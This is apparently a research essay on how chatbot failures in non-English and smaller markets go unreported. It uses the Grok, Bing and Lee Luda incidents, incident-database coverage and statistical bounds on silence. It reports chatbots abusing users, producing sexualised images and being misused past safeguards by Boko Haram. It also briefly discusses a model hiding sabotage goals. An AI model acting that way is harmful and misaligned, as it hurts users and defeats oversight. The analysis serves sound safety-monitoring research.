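Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it privately or tag it in a post on the social network X, where it replies in public. On 8 July 2025, it began answering Turkish users with vulgar abuse, some of it aimed at President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. By the next day, a court in Ankara had ordered restrictions on access to Grok's content. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, which gave prosecutors a legal reason to act that they would not have had if Grok had insulted only its users.

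Grok, a foreign company's chatbot, misbehaved in Turkish, and the public recognised the problem within about a day. The posts also reached the Turkish authorities quickly. This is only a limited counterexample to the Bing case, because nobody can tell how long xAI would have taken to respond to the Turkish posts alone. Grok was also posting praise of Adolf Hitler in English on the same day, so xAI had an English-language scandal to deal with whether or not anyone in Turkey complained. The company later traced Grok's behaviour to a change that had been live for about 16 hours.

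### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok's images

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases minors, so that they appeared undressed or in sexualised poses. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok around 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed about a day later. They were the first countries to block it, while authorities in much larger markets were still investigating or sending warnings.

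Both governments acted quickly, but they did not discover the problem. The images had already caused an outcry in several countries, including Britain and India, in the first days of January. The fault did not depend on language, because anyone could see what had happened to a photograph. The largest groups of users find shared problems like this one for everyone else, so the case is better evidence about enforcement in smaller markets than about detection.

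The Malaysian regulator had sent notices to X earlier in January, and it objected that X, in its replies, relied mainly on users to report harmful images. This approach depends on users being willing and able to report.

### The dates compared

The table sets out the same points for each case, with the public launch of Bing as a comparison. The dates for Lee Luda and Grok are approximate.

| Case | First occurrence | First known report | Recognition | What drew attention |
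|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing trial in India | Unknown; tests began in late 2020 | 23 November 2022 | Behaviour by 17 February 2023; thread on 20 February | The public launch, then a researcher who found the thread |
| Bing public launch | On or soon after 7 February 2023 | Within about a week | By 17 February 2023 | Public posts and American journalists |
| Lee Luda, South Korea | On or soon after its launch in late December 2020 | By early January 2021 | About 11 January 2021 | Shared screenshots and the national press |
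| Grok in Turkish | 8 July 2025 | The same day | 8–9 July 2025 | Public replies, insults to the president, prosecutors |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Within days | First days of January 2026 | Public images, then regulators in several countries |

In the cases outside the United States, the time between the first report and recognition ranged from about a day to almost three months. It also varied widely for English-speaking users. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within two days of completing the rollout, while Anthropic took weeks to open an investigation into its routing error. In these cases, neither the users' language nor their country predicts how quickly a problem was recognised.

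Visibility better explains which problems were noticed. Grok's replies and images appeared on a public network, where thousands of strangers could see each one, and Lee Luda had hundreds of thousands of users who shared screenshots. Gupta's conversation was private until Gupta posted it on a forum that few people read.

The size of the audience can greatly affect whether a fault is reported. Suppose that each person who sees a bad reply has a one in a thousand chance of making a useful report. If only the user sees it, the chance of a report is 0.1%. If 1,000 people see it and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, which makes the same fault in the same country over 600 times as likely to be reported. Real viewers don't decide independently, since many will assume that someone else has complained, but a public reply is still much more likely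 to be reported than a private one.

Whether a fault draws attention also depends on its subject. Insults to a head of state or sexualised pictures of real people give newspapers a story and prosecutors or regulators a reason to act. Less dramatic faults, such as missing sources in Twi, give them neither, even in a country with an alert press and strict laws.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

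Three of the four regional cases surfaced quickly, if the Grok images count as regional. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate of the share of problems in smaller markets that surface quickly. Even if the four were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%.

The four cases are not a random sample either. We know about them because they became news, and a problem that nobody recognised can't appear in the table. Cases that take a long time to be noticed are especially likely to be missing. The Indian complaint came to light only because the same chatbot was involved in a famous scandal, a researcher found the thread, and the forum page was still online. A similar complaint about a less famous chatbot would probably have gone unnoticed.

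This selection also distorts the observed delays. In the earlier example of a small language with weaker reporting, the mean wait for a first report was 4,000 days for a more frequent problem and 40,000 for a rarer one. Suppose there are 1,000 problems of each kind and the developer replaces its model after a year, so only problems reported within 365 days become known.

| Mean wait for a first report | Problems reported within a year, out of 1,000 | Average wait among those reported |
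|---|---|---|
| 4,000 days | 87 | 180 days |
| 40,000 days | 9 | 182 days |

The true mean waits differ by a factor of ten, but the known cases look almost the same, so comparing only their dates would suggest that the two kinds of problem surface equally fast. The difference is in how many problems never surface. Measuring that would require a list of problems compiled without relying on reports, and no such list exists for chatbots in India or Indonesia. The Bing case therefore shows that a clear complaint from a smaller market can go unrecognised for three months, but not how often this happens.

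## What incident databases show about regions and languages

Public incident databases cover many more cases than the few that are well known, but two of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), get most of their entries from the news. A count of incidents by country therefore also reflects where journalists write about AI and who reads their work. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

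### How each database collects entries

Anyone can send a report to AIID through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the whole database as of 10 March 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Most contributors had submitted only one report, but a few had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former AIID editors.

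Aviation inspired AIID, but aviation databases contain the findings of specialist investigators. Most AI failures are not investigated this way, so AIID relies mainly on news and trade media. Richards and colleagues warn that this reliance biases the sample and heavily affects the database's statistics. Mengesha and colleagues cite the Richards paper, among others, on the bias towards dramatic events reported in English.

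AIM uses software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM draws on Event Registry, a platform that handles over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and AIM lists the event under the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to fill in details such as the country. Finally, AIM compares the event with similar entries and merges any that match.

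This process covers far more news than volunteers could read, but it makes mistakes that an editor would probably catch. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), a Slovenian paper by researchers who helped build AIM, reports two entries for Slovenia. One was about Microsoft's carbon emissions, which AIM had linked to Slovenia because an article mentioned that the company used more electricity than the country did. AIM has since changed how it assigns countries, but a single error like this can still double the count for a small country.

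AIM also splits some stories into several entries. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about a lawsuit or an inquiry can become a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

### Which languages the databases cover

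The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepted only English reports until August 2022. McGregor and Varela (2022), in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, then announced that it would take reports in 133 languages. The list included Amharic, Hausa, Tigrinya and Yoruba, but not Nigerian Pidgin. AIID's software labels each report with its original language and translates it into the website's languages. These were English and Spanish at first, and now include French (AIID, *Unknown generative AI systems*).

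McGregor and Varela found the translations between English and Spanish understandable but awkward and inconsistent. For the other languages, they did not trust the worst translations enough to offer them to readers. They recommended linking each translation to the original text so that readers who know the language can check it. Translations of this quality seem good enough for learning that an incident happened, but not for judging whether a chatbot's reply in Tigrinya was a threat or a joke.

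A database that accepts reports in a language may still not receive any. Croatian and Bulgarian were on the 2022 list, but AIID was still missing incidents from the two countries in early 2026, when its editor Daniel Atherton began searching news sites and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 109 incidents that AIID added between February and April. Twelve of them concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. These four countries have about 15 million people, or 0.2% of the world's population, but account for 11% of the new entries.

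The number of AIID entries for the Balkans rose that spring because somebody looked for incidents there, not because AI had become more dangerous. The earlier count was therefore low at least partly for lack of searching. The same could easily be true of other regions that nobody has searched in this way.

It is less clear which languages AIM covers. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, mentions more than 150,000 English articles a day. The current description gives the same number without the word "English" and lists no languages. The OECD may have widened the coverage or only changed the wording.

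Recent entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) suggest that it now picks up some news from outside the English-speaking press. One describes a WhatsApp fraud in the Turkish city of Kocaeli, and another a Bulgarian ombudsman's objections to automated reviews of disability decisions. However, English-language outlets in Turkey and Bulgaria could have carried both stories, so these entries do not prove that AIM draws on non-English sources.

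Research on news coverage of AI can have a similar limitation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in six countries cover AI risks, but it uses only articles in English. South Africa is the only African country in the sample.

Counts by country also hide language gaps within a country. They would list one of AIID's new entries only as a US incident, although it concerns the AI phone system of Washington state's licensing department, which reportedly failed to provide service in Spanish to callers who asked for it.

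### Africa's share of the entries

African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, or about 18% of the world's population, so its share of people is about 14 times its share of AIM incidents and four times its share of AIID incidents.

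Comparing Africa's share of incidents with its 18% share of world population is a poor test of under-reporting, because people who don't use AI don't encounter problems in chatbot conversations. Africans almost certainly use AI less than people elsewhere, since a smaller proportion of them are online, so Africa's share of incidents would be below 18% even if every African incident reached the databases. The useful comparison is with Africa's share of AI use, which measures exposure (N).

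Iradukunda reports that AI use in Africa is growing but gives no figure for the continent's share. Counts of conversations by language would miss the many Africans who write to chatbots in English or French. But one can work out what different shares of use would imply. If a is Africa's share of entries and u is its share of use, then

entries per unit of use in Africa, relative to the rest of the world = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [u / (1 − u)]

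A result of 1 means that the same amount of use leads to the same number of entries in Africa as elsewhere. The shares of use in this table are assumptions, not estimates.

| Africa's share of AI use | Relative entries per unit of use, AIM | Relative entries per unit of use, AIID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 2% | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 8% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If Africa has 2% of the world's AI use, it is under-represented in AIM but over-represented in AIID. If it has 8%, it is under-represented in both. The case for under-reporting therefore depends on which database one uses and on an estimate of Africa's share of AI use that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

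Even a result of 1 would not prove that reporting works equally well, because more frequent failures in Africa could make up for weaker reporting.

### Why the two figures differ

The threefold difference between AIM and AIID could come from how they collect entries. Iradukunda says AIID scans African news sources and fact-checking services, which should raise Africa's share. AIM appears to have relied on English-language articles until November 2024, a period that covers 57 of the 78 months behind the African figures. An English-only collection can still include stories from Nigeria or Kenya, but it would miss most of the news from Senegal, Mozambique or Algeria.

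Duplicates could also lower Africa's share in AIM. If Africa had four incidents and the rest of the world had 100, Africa's true share would be 3.8%. But if each incident elsewhere stayed in the news long enough to produce three entries, and each African incident produced one, Africa's share of entries would be only 1.3%. These figures are invented, but they show that splitting incidents into several entries could explain the whole difference between the databases, even if both had found the same events.

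The underlying numbers are also small. Atherton reports that AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. If the 4.2% applied to all of those entries, there would be about 68 African incidents. If a search like the one in the Balkans added 50 more, the share would rise to about 7% without any change in what AI systems do in Africa. AIM's 1.3% would be about 120 of the 9,218 incidents counted in the spring, so AIM probably has more African entries than AIID despite the lower percentage.

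AIM's geographic pattern carries over into research that combines the databases. Of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from AIM, only 47 from AIID, and the rest from AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. *Whose Risks Count?* took about two-thirds of its 9,001 incidents from AIM. Incidents from regions that AIM covers poorly will therefore be scarce in these studies too.

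### Most African entries are not about chatbots misbehaving

Most of the African incidents are deepfakes, scams and other fraud. The number of people who see deepfake advertisements would be a better measure of exposure to these incidents than the amount of AI use in Africa, because a victim may never have used an AI product and the person who made the advertisement may live on another continent. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per exposure, they had to leave the question unclassified.

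Iradukunda suggests these incidents dominate because they are easier to discover than harms that are spread thinly or happen inside institutions. Weak monitoring would miss those less visible harms first. This is plausible, but fraud and misinformation are also prominent in AIID's other entries. In Atherton's list of 109 new incidents, scams and consumer fraud formed the largest group, with 22, followed by political misinformation, with 16. Only nine concerned chatbots and AI companions.

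None of those nine was African, but one involved Yuanbao, a chatbot by the Chinese company Tencent. On 2 January 2026, it reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help with code. AIID, an English-language database, had added the incident by the end of April, less than four months later. It probably helped that Yuanbao is part of WeChat, one of the most widely used apps in China.

There are so few entries about chatbots that a regional breakdown provides almost no evidence about behavioural problems in language models. If Africa supplied 4.2% of entries of every kind, the expected number of African entries in a group of nine would be 0.4, so finding none is unsurprising. The African figures are better evidence of how well the databases cover fraud than of how well anyone detects a chatbot's faults in Hausa.

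### Estimating what both databases missed

One way to estimate how many incidents are missing is to compare the two lists. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are absent from their registers. Suppose one database contains 60 incidents, another contains 40, and 24 appear in both. The first database has found 24 of the second one's 40, or 60%. If it has found 60% of all incidents too, then its 60 entries imply a total of 100. In general,

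estimated total = (entries in list A × entries in list B) ÷ entries in both

The two lists contain 76 different incidents between them, so the estimate is that both missed another 24.

The calculation assumes that an incident's appearance in one list doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. This assumption doesn't hold for AIM and AIID because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, they probably draw on many of the same sources. Both lists are likely to include an incident reported in a large American newspaper and to miss one reported only on a local radio station in Chad. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, which lowers the estimated total.

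Suppose instead that there are really 200 incidents, of which large news outlets cover 100. One database includes 60% of those 100, the other includes 40%, and neither includes any of the rest. The lists again contain 60 and 40 entries with 24 in common, so the estimate is still 100, half the true number. If each database also included 5% of the less visible incidents, independently, the estimate would rise only to about 121.

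The self-harm cases show the same limit with real data. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six entries about individual people in AIID and three in AIM after removing duplicates. They do not say how many cases appeared in both databases. If all three AIM cases were also in AIID, capture-recapture would give an estimated total of six, and if only one was, the total would be 18. Both totals are far below the estimated 4 million American conversations with a bad reply that year. Capture-recapture estimates only how many events of the kind that reach the news are missing, and most bad replies don't lead to an injury or a death.

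Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If a researcher fails to recognise six of the 24 shared incidents in the first example, the overlap falls to 18 and the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Translated reports make missed matches more likely, because the same person's or product's name can be spelled in different ways.

Capture-recapture is also unstable for small regions. If one list has eight incidents and the other has six, the estimated total is 16 when three incidents appear in both lists, but 48 when only one does. For a country like Slovenia, with two entries in AIM in 2024, the result would be meaningless. The method is probably more useful for showing that a large group of incidents is incomplete than for comparing how incomplete the records are in Ghana and Germany.

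### A problem found outside the usual channels

In July 2026, a report described extensive use of AI models by Boko Haram, an armed group that operates around Lake Chad. According to Iradukunda, members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely available chatbots to help plan attacks, and found ways around the models' safeguards. The account includes members' own views on weapons, which suggests the research involved people with direct knowledge of the group.

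A system that relies on complaints would probably miss this problem. The users were getting the help they wanted, so they had no reason to report it to the developer or a journalist, and their victims could not see the conversations. Developers might have noticed the accounts through their own monitoring, but the public would have learned of the problem only if the developers announced it. Almost no users would report a problem of this kind in any language, and field research is one of the few ways outsiders can discover it.

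The case does not show that the safeguards were weaker in an African language. Iradukunda discusses language as a separate risk, and the group's methods might work just as well in English. The named models are all available in many other countries, so a weakness that researchers find near Lake Chad can matter elsewhere too. This gives developers a practical reason to pay for monitoring in places that bring them little revenue.

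The report also shows that incident counts are a poor measure of frequency. A database could record the report as a single entry whether Boko Haram's members had held ten such conversations or ten thousand.

### Uneven coverage and delay

The African figures are shares of entries, so they don't measure how long it took to discover a problem. A region can have few entries even if each one appeared promptly. The databases give good evidence of uneven coverage, but showing slower discovery would require dates for each incident.

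AIID's new entries from south-eastern Europe include dates, and many of the events are old. Eight of the 12 entries concern events from before 2025, compared with six of the other 97 in Atherton's list. One is about a December 2023 video that used a fake voice of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić to promote an investment scheme. AIID added it more than two years later.

This is a delay in cataloguing, which can be much longer than the delay in discovery. Atherton was searching published news and fact-checks, so somebody in Croatia had already recognised the video as a fake, possibly within days. He was also looking for incidents that AIID had missed, which tends to turn up old ones. A similar search of local British newspapers might also find old incidents. In the same three months, AIID added two British gambling cases, one from 2021 and one from 2017, although both were reported in English.

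A better measure would be the time from the start of an incident to the first published report, compared across languages. Researchers could attempt this with AIID's records, which include dates for many incidents and reports, but the start of an incident is often unknown. *Whose Risks Count?* found when the harm began for only 1,036 of 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, it used the date under which a database listed the incident, which may be the day the news came out. If so, a problem that went unnoticed for a year would appear to have been discovered immediately.

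## What an absence of reports shows

None of the nine chatbot incidents that the AI Incident Database added in spring 2026 came from Africa. Suppose that a developer's complaint queue holds nothing in Hausa either. The developer might conclude that its model has no serious problem among Hausa speakers. This is the track-record argument applied to one group of users, and it needs five premises:

1. Hausa speakers have used the model enough for the problem to show.
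2. If the model had the problem, it would have occurred in their conversations.
3. Some of the people affected would have noticed it and reported it.
4. At least one report would have reached someone who recognised the problem.
5. Nobody has recognised such a report.

If all five conditions hold, the absence of reports is good evidence that the model lacks the problem. If Hausa speakers rarely use the model, or nobody who handles complaints can read Hausa, the developer would probably have heard nothing whether or not the model had the problem.

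### Testing the premises

Whether a group has used a model enough depends on the kind of use as well as the amount. Microsoft's Sydney turned hostile mainly in long conversations, so short ones were unlikely to reveal the problem. How long the group has been using the model matters too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how many patients researchers studied, and for how long, whenever a trial finds no harm. If dependence on a chatbot takes six months to develop, it can't appear in the first six weeks after release, however many people use the chatbot.

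Developers can count conversations but may not know much about what people are doing in them. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about how its own staff use them.

A model can also have a fault that its users never trigger. If it gives the wrong dose for an uncommon medicine when asked in Amharic, the error does not appear until somebody asks that question. Anthropic makes a related distinction between dangerous goals that a model pursues across most of its conversations and "context-dependent misalignment", which appears only in a narrow set of situations. Anthropic considers its case that a model lacks the context-dependent form somewhat weaker, because it depends more on which scenarios the company tested. The company assumes that some rare forms may remain undiscovered.

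One result for Claude Opus 4.6 supports this caution. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business test that was not intended to measure alignment, the model showed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have predicted from its main alignment tests.

Languages probably differ most on the premise about noticing and reporting. *Missing data as data*, an article about drawing conclusions from gaps in data, gives the example of a city without reported burglaries. If 99% of residents truthfully say they have had no burglary, burglary there is at least rare. The same answer from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. Complaint records are weaker evidence than either survey, because hardly anyone writes to a developer to say that nothing went wrong. A Hausa speaker who had a good conversation and one who had a bad conversation and gave up both leave no complaint. Thumbs-up clicks are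 a partial exception, but people can also give them to wrong answers that sound right.

A model capable of sabotage might also conceal its goals. Anthropic accepts that such a model might do nothing noticeable for many months after release, so its clean record would be poor evidence of safety. The company thinks this is very unlikely for current models because it would expect to have seen warning signs from less careful failures first. A model that mistranslates a hospital letter isn't concealing anything, so for ordinary problems, what an absence of reports shows depends on whether users and staff are paying attention.

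People can fail to recognise a problem even when a model is heavily used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was missing for eleven months. The contractors could hardly have reported it, since a person who never asks about biological weapons can't tell whether a filter for such questions is running.

The claim that nobody has recognised a report also depends on where people looked. Mikhail Parakhin, for example, mistakenly said that nobody had complained about Sydney. A developer that checks only its English complaints can truthfully say it found no reports, but this doesn't establish that none exist in other languages.

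### When silence counts as evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober used the law of likelihood in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) to assess the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. According to this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the observation is more probable when the first is true than when the second is true. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is.

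Sober's central example is the search for a fossil midway in form between two living species. If finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, then searching and finding none must be some evidence that they don't, because a failed search is slightly more probable if no such animal ever lived. But few animals become fossils, and people find only some of those, so the search would probably have failed even if the animal had lived. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong if it means that absence is never evidence, but it is a fair warning that the evidence may be very weak.

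Sober also discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net whose holes let every small fish escape. The catch contains only large fish whether or not the lake has small ones, so it provides no evidence about small fish. Similarly, a complaint process in which nobody can read Hausa will produce no recognised complaints in Hausa, however well or badly the model behaves, so their absence provides no evidence about its behaviour in that language.

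For a deployed model, the comparison is between the chance of silence with the problem and the chance of silence without it. With n now standing for a group's total number of conversations, the expected number of reports if the problem exists is n × r × q, and the chance of receiving none is

P(silence if the problem exists) ≈ e^(−nrq)

If the model lacks the problem, silence is certain unless someone complains by mistake. Mistaken complaints that are equally common with and without the problem lower the chance of silence by the same factor in both cases, so they don't affect what silence shows. How strongly silence counts against the problem therefore depends only on how many correct reports one would expect if the problem existed. If that number is 0.01, silence is 99% likely even with the problem, so it is very weak evidence that the problem is absent.

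### An upper bound after zero reports

Silence can also limit how common a problem could be. One conversation leads to a recognised report with probability rq, so the chance that none of n independent conversations does is (1 − rq)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − rq)^n = 0.05

rq = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

r ≈ 3/(nq)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form, without q, for early medical trials with few patients. If r were above the bound, the chance of getting no reports would have been less than 5%.

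Medical researchers call the version without q the rule of three. It suits trials because staff examine patients and look for side effects, which keeps q fairly close to 1. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Nobody checks most chatbot conversations, so a million of them are not comparable to a million examined patients.

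The table shows the bound for the large English-speaking market and the small language from the six-step example, using the same invented values of q.

| Who would receive the report | q | Bound after 1 million conversations | Bound after 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reporting | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.003% |
| Developer, large market | 0.02 | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| Public database, large market | 0.008 | 0.0375% | 0.375% |
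| Developer, small language | 0.00125 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Public database, small language | 0.00025 | 1.2% | 12% |

With perfect reporting, a million conversations without a report limit the problem to 3 in a million. With the small language's q for a public database, the problem could occur in 1.2% of conversations, or 12,000 of the million, and the database would still have a 5% chance of containing no report of it. With fewer than 12,000 conversations in total, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so the problem could occur in every conversation and the chance of no report would still be above 5%.

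These figures assume a known q, but developers and database operators rarely know it. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.008 or 0.00025. After a million conversations without a report, the bound is about 0.92%, which is close to the 1.2% for the lower value and about 25 times the bound for the higher one. The absence of reports is therefore almost as weak as evidence when q is uncertain as when q is known to be low.

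The bound also assumes that staff would recognise a problem from a single report. If they recognise a problem only after ten reports, the absence of a recognised problem means that fewer than ten arrived. The 3 in the formula then becomes 15.7, the expected number of reports at which fewer than ten would arrive 5% of the time. For a million conversations and a q of 0.008, the bound rises from 0.0375% to about 0.2%.

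Reports from the same person's conversations are also not independent, because some people complain often and others never do. Suppose that 2,000 people hold the 100,000 conversations in the small language, and that one person in 4,000 reports every fault while everyone else reports none. The average q is still 0.00025, but there is a 61% chance that the group includes nobody who reports faults. The chance of receiving no reports would then be at least 61% whatever the value of r, and the 12% bound would be far too low. Real behaviour lies between this extreme and full independence, so 3/(nq) is often too low for a small group.

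### How far silence should change a belief

An upper bound leaves open whether the problem exists at all. That depends on how plausible it was beforehand, which Bayes' rule combines with the evidence from silence:

odds after silence = odds before × e^(−nrq)

Suppose a developer initially estimates a 50% chance that its model has a problem that would occur once in 100,000 conversations. The table shows how the developer should revise that estimate after receiving no reports.

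| Conversations | q | Expected reports if the problem exists | Chance of silence if it exists | Probability of the problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| 1 million | 0.008 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 48.0% |
| 1 million | 0.00025 | 0.0025 | 99.75% | 49.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.008 | 80 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 billion | 0.00025 | 2.5 | 8.2% | 7.6% |

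At the two realistic values of q, a million conversations without a report barely reduce the 50% probability that the problem exists. With a billion conversations at the higher q, the developer would expect 80 reports if the problem existed, so receiving none is overwhelming evidence against it. Even at the lower q, a billion conversations without a report reduce the probability from 50% to 7.6%.

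A developer that began with a probability of 10% would end at 9.3% after a million conversations at the higher q. With evidence this weak, both developers' conclusions would come almost entirely from what they believed before release, even if they described those conclusions as lessons from deployment.

To lower the probability that the problem exists from 50% to 5%, the developer needs about 37 million conversations without a report at the higher q and 1.2 billion at the lower one. A language with 100,000 conversations a day would take about a year to reach the first total and 32 years to reach the second.

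As with Sober's fossils, a report can be much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of a mistaken report that looks genuine. After a million conversations at the higher q, a recognised report would raise the probability of the problem from 50% to almost 99%, while silence would lower it only to 48%. A developer could therefore, without contradiction, treat one well-documented complaint in Amharic as a serious warning and a year without complaints as almost no reassurance.

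### Why a pooled record hides small groups

Developers and reviewers usually discuss a model's record as a whole. A model might have 100 million conversations and no reports of some problem. All but 100,000 of those conversations come from a large market with a q of 0.008, and the rest are in a small language with a q of 0.00025. Applying the large market's q to the whole record gives a bound of 3.75 in a million.

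For the small language alone, the upper bound on the problem's rate is 12%. If the problem occurs at that rate there and nowhere else, it affects 12,000 conversations. That is 120 per million across the whole record, or 32 times the supposed upper bound for the whole record. The calculation of that bound fails because it assumes those 12,000 occurrences are as likely to be reported as occurrences in English. The actual expected number of reports is three, so there is about a 5% chance of receiving none.

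Better reporting would reduce the error but not remove it. If speakers of the small language were as likely to report a problem as people in the large market, the bound for their 100,000 conversations would still be 0.375%, a thousand times the pooled figure.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for judging drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If a trial has 3,000 adults and 30 children, and none of them suffer a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 0.1% for adults and about 10% for children. Using the adult limit to reassure parents about the risk to their children would be a mistake. So would using the safety record of English conversations to reassure Tigrinya speakers, unless there is some independent reason to think that the model behaves similarly in both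 languages.

Combining the small languages is of limited help. Eighty languages with 100,000 conversations each provide 8 million conversations, and at a q of 0.00025 the bound for their average falls to 0.15%. But a fault that occurs in only one of them could still affect about 12% of that language's conversations.

### From a clean English record to other languages

A developer can reply that all these users talk to the same model, so if hundreds of millions of English conversations have revealed no sign of a problem, the model probably doesn't have it. Users of other languages would then benefit from that evidence even if they never file a report.

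This reply is right about problems that English speakers would also encounter. Suppose the odds are even that a model has some problem in Tigrinya, and let c be the chance that such a problem would also appear in English. If the English record is good enough to rule out any shared problem, then

P(problem in Tigrinya after English silence) = (1 − c)/(2 − c)

When c is 0.9, the probability falls from 50% to about 9%. When c is 0.5, it falls to 33%, and when c is 0.1, it falls only to 47%. More English conversations can't lower these figures, because problems that do not occur in English won't appear in them.

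c depends on the cause of the problem. It should be close to 1 for a server fault that affects requests regardless of language. It should also be high for the kind of sabotage that Anthropic's main argument addresses. Anthropic defines a coherent misaligned goal as one that a model pursues across a wide range of interactions, so a model with such a goal would presumably show some sign of it in English. c is probably fairly high for flattery caused by a faulty update too, although the flattery might be stronger in some languages than in others.

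For other problems, such as Google Translate's "insecticide" error in Tigrinya or a request that a model refuses in every language except Javanese, c is close to zero.

An absence of reports is harder to interpret for refusals in general. Refusals partly carry over from English to other languages. In the study of 61 configurations, 22 had their highest bypass rate in English, so for those 22 a clean English record would be better evidence about other languages than one might assume. But a developer can learn whether its own model is like this only by testing it in several languages, and the test results would then be more direct evidence than the absence of complaints.

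The reply has the same structure as an argument Anthropic makes about successive models. In February 2026, the company inferred that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly from the clean record of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic said this inference requires similar training, an older model that is not dramatically less capable, and good visibility into the older model's use. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the same kind of inference less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases.

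These conditions are also a reasonable test of an inference from one language to another, though Anthropic did not write them for that purpose. English and Yoruba differ in both training and capability, since developers do most safety training in English and the models have seen far less Yoruba text. Dutch is closer to English in both respects, so an inference from English to Dutch deserves more weight. Two languages within one model are in one respect closer than two successive models, because the same learned parameters produce the replies in both languages. Broad tendencies are therefore likely to carry over, but the model may still have learned a wrong word in one language.

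### How developers use deployment experience

Anthropic came to rely more on deployment experience in its risk reports. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) left out most evidence from after Claude Opus 4's release, so that the analysis would also apply readily to later models with similar abilities. By February 2026, experience with earlier models was part of the first main claim in Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 did not have dangerous coherent goals. The other main claims were that tests of Opus 4.6 had found no such goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. Anthropic did not consider any of these claims sufficient on its own.

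The February argument relies on more than an absence of complaints. Anthropic also cites searches for signs of misalignment by its own researchers and outsiders. It examined conversations from a trial release of Opus 4.6, using data that customers had agreed to share, and found moderate differences from Opus 4.5. The results varied with the method of evaluation, but none raised significant unexpected concerns. Searches like these increase q because they can reveal problems that no user reported.

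The February and April statements of the argument both refer to wide deployment, high-stakes uses and warning signs without dividing deployment experience by language. The April update sets aside risks from external use because only a small set of customers could use the model it covers.

This omission only slightly weakens Anthropic's argument. The reports focus on models that could sabotage research or insert hidden weaknesses into code, especially within Anthropic, where staff use the models heavily and the company monitors them. A Tamil speaker's medical question has little bearing on those risks. The omission would matter much more if Anthropic or a reviewer used the same record to argue that the model treats all its users well. A safety case for Tamil speakers would need to state how many conversations they had with the model, who could read their complaints, and how else anyone had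 looked for problems in Tamil.

METR, too, drew some confidence from the weeks that Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use. The same period without reports can support a much weaker conclusion for some groups than for others. In a market with 10 million conversations a day and a reporting probability (q) of 0.008, three weeks without a report limit a problem to about 2 in a million conversations. In a language with 100,000 conversations a day and a q of 0.00025, the limit is about 0.6%, which is 3,200 times higher. Major incidents probably have a higher q than rude replies in both groups, which would make METR's inference stronger than in these examples. However, the limits would still differ by a factor of 3,200 if q rose by the same factor in both groups.

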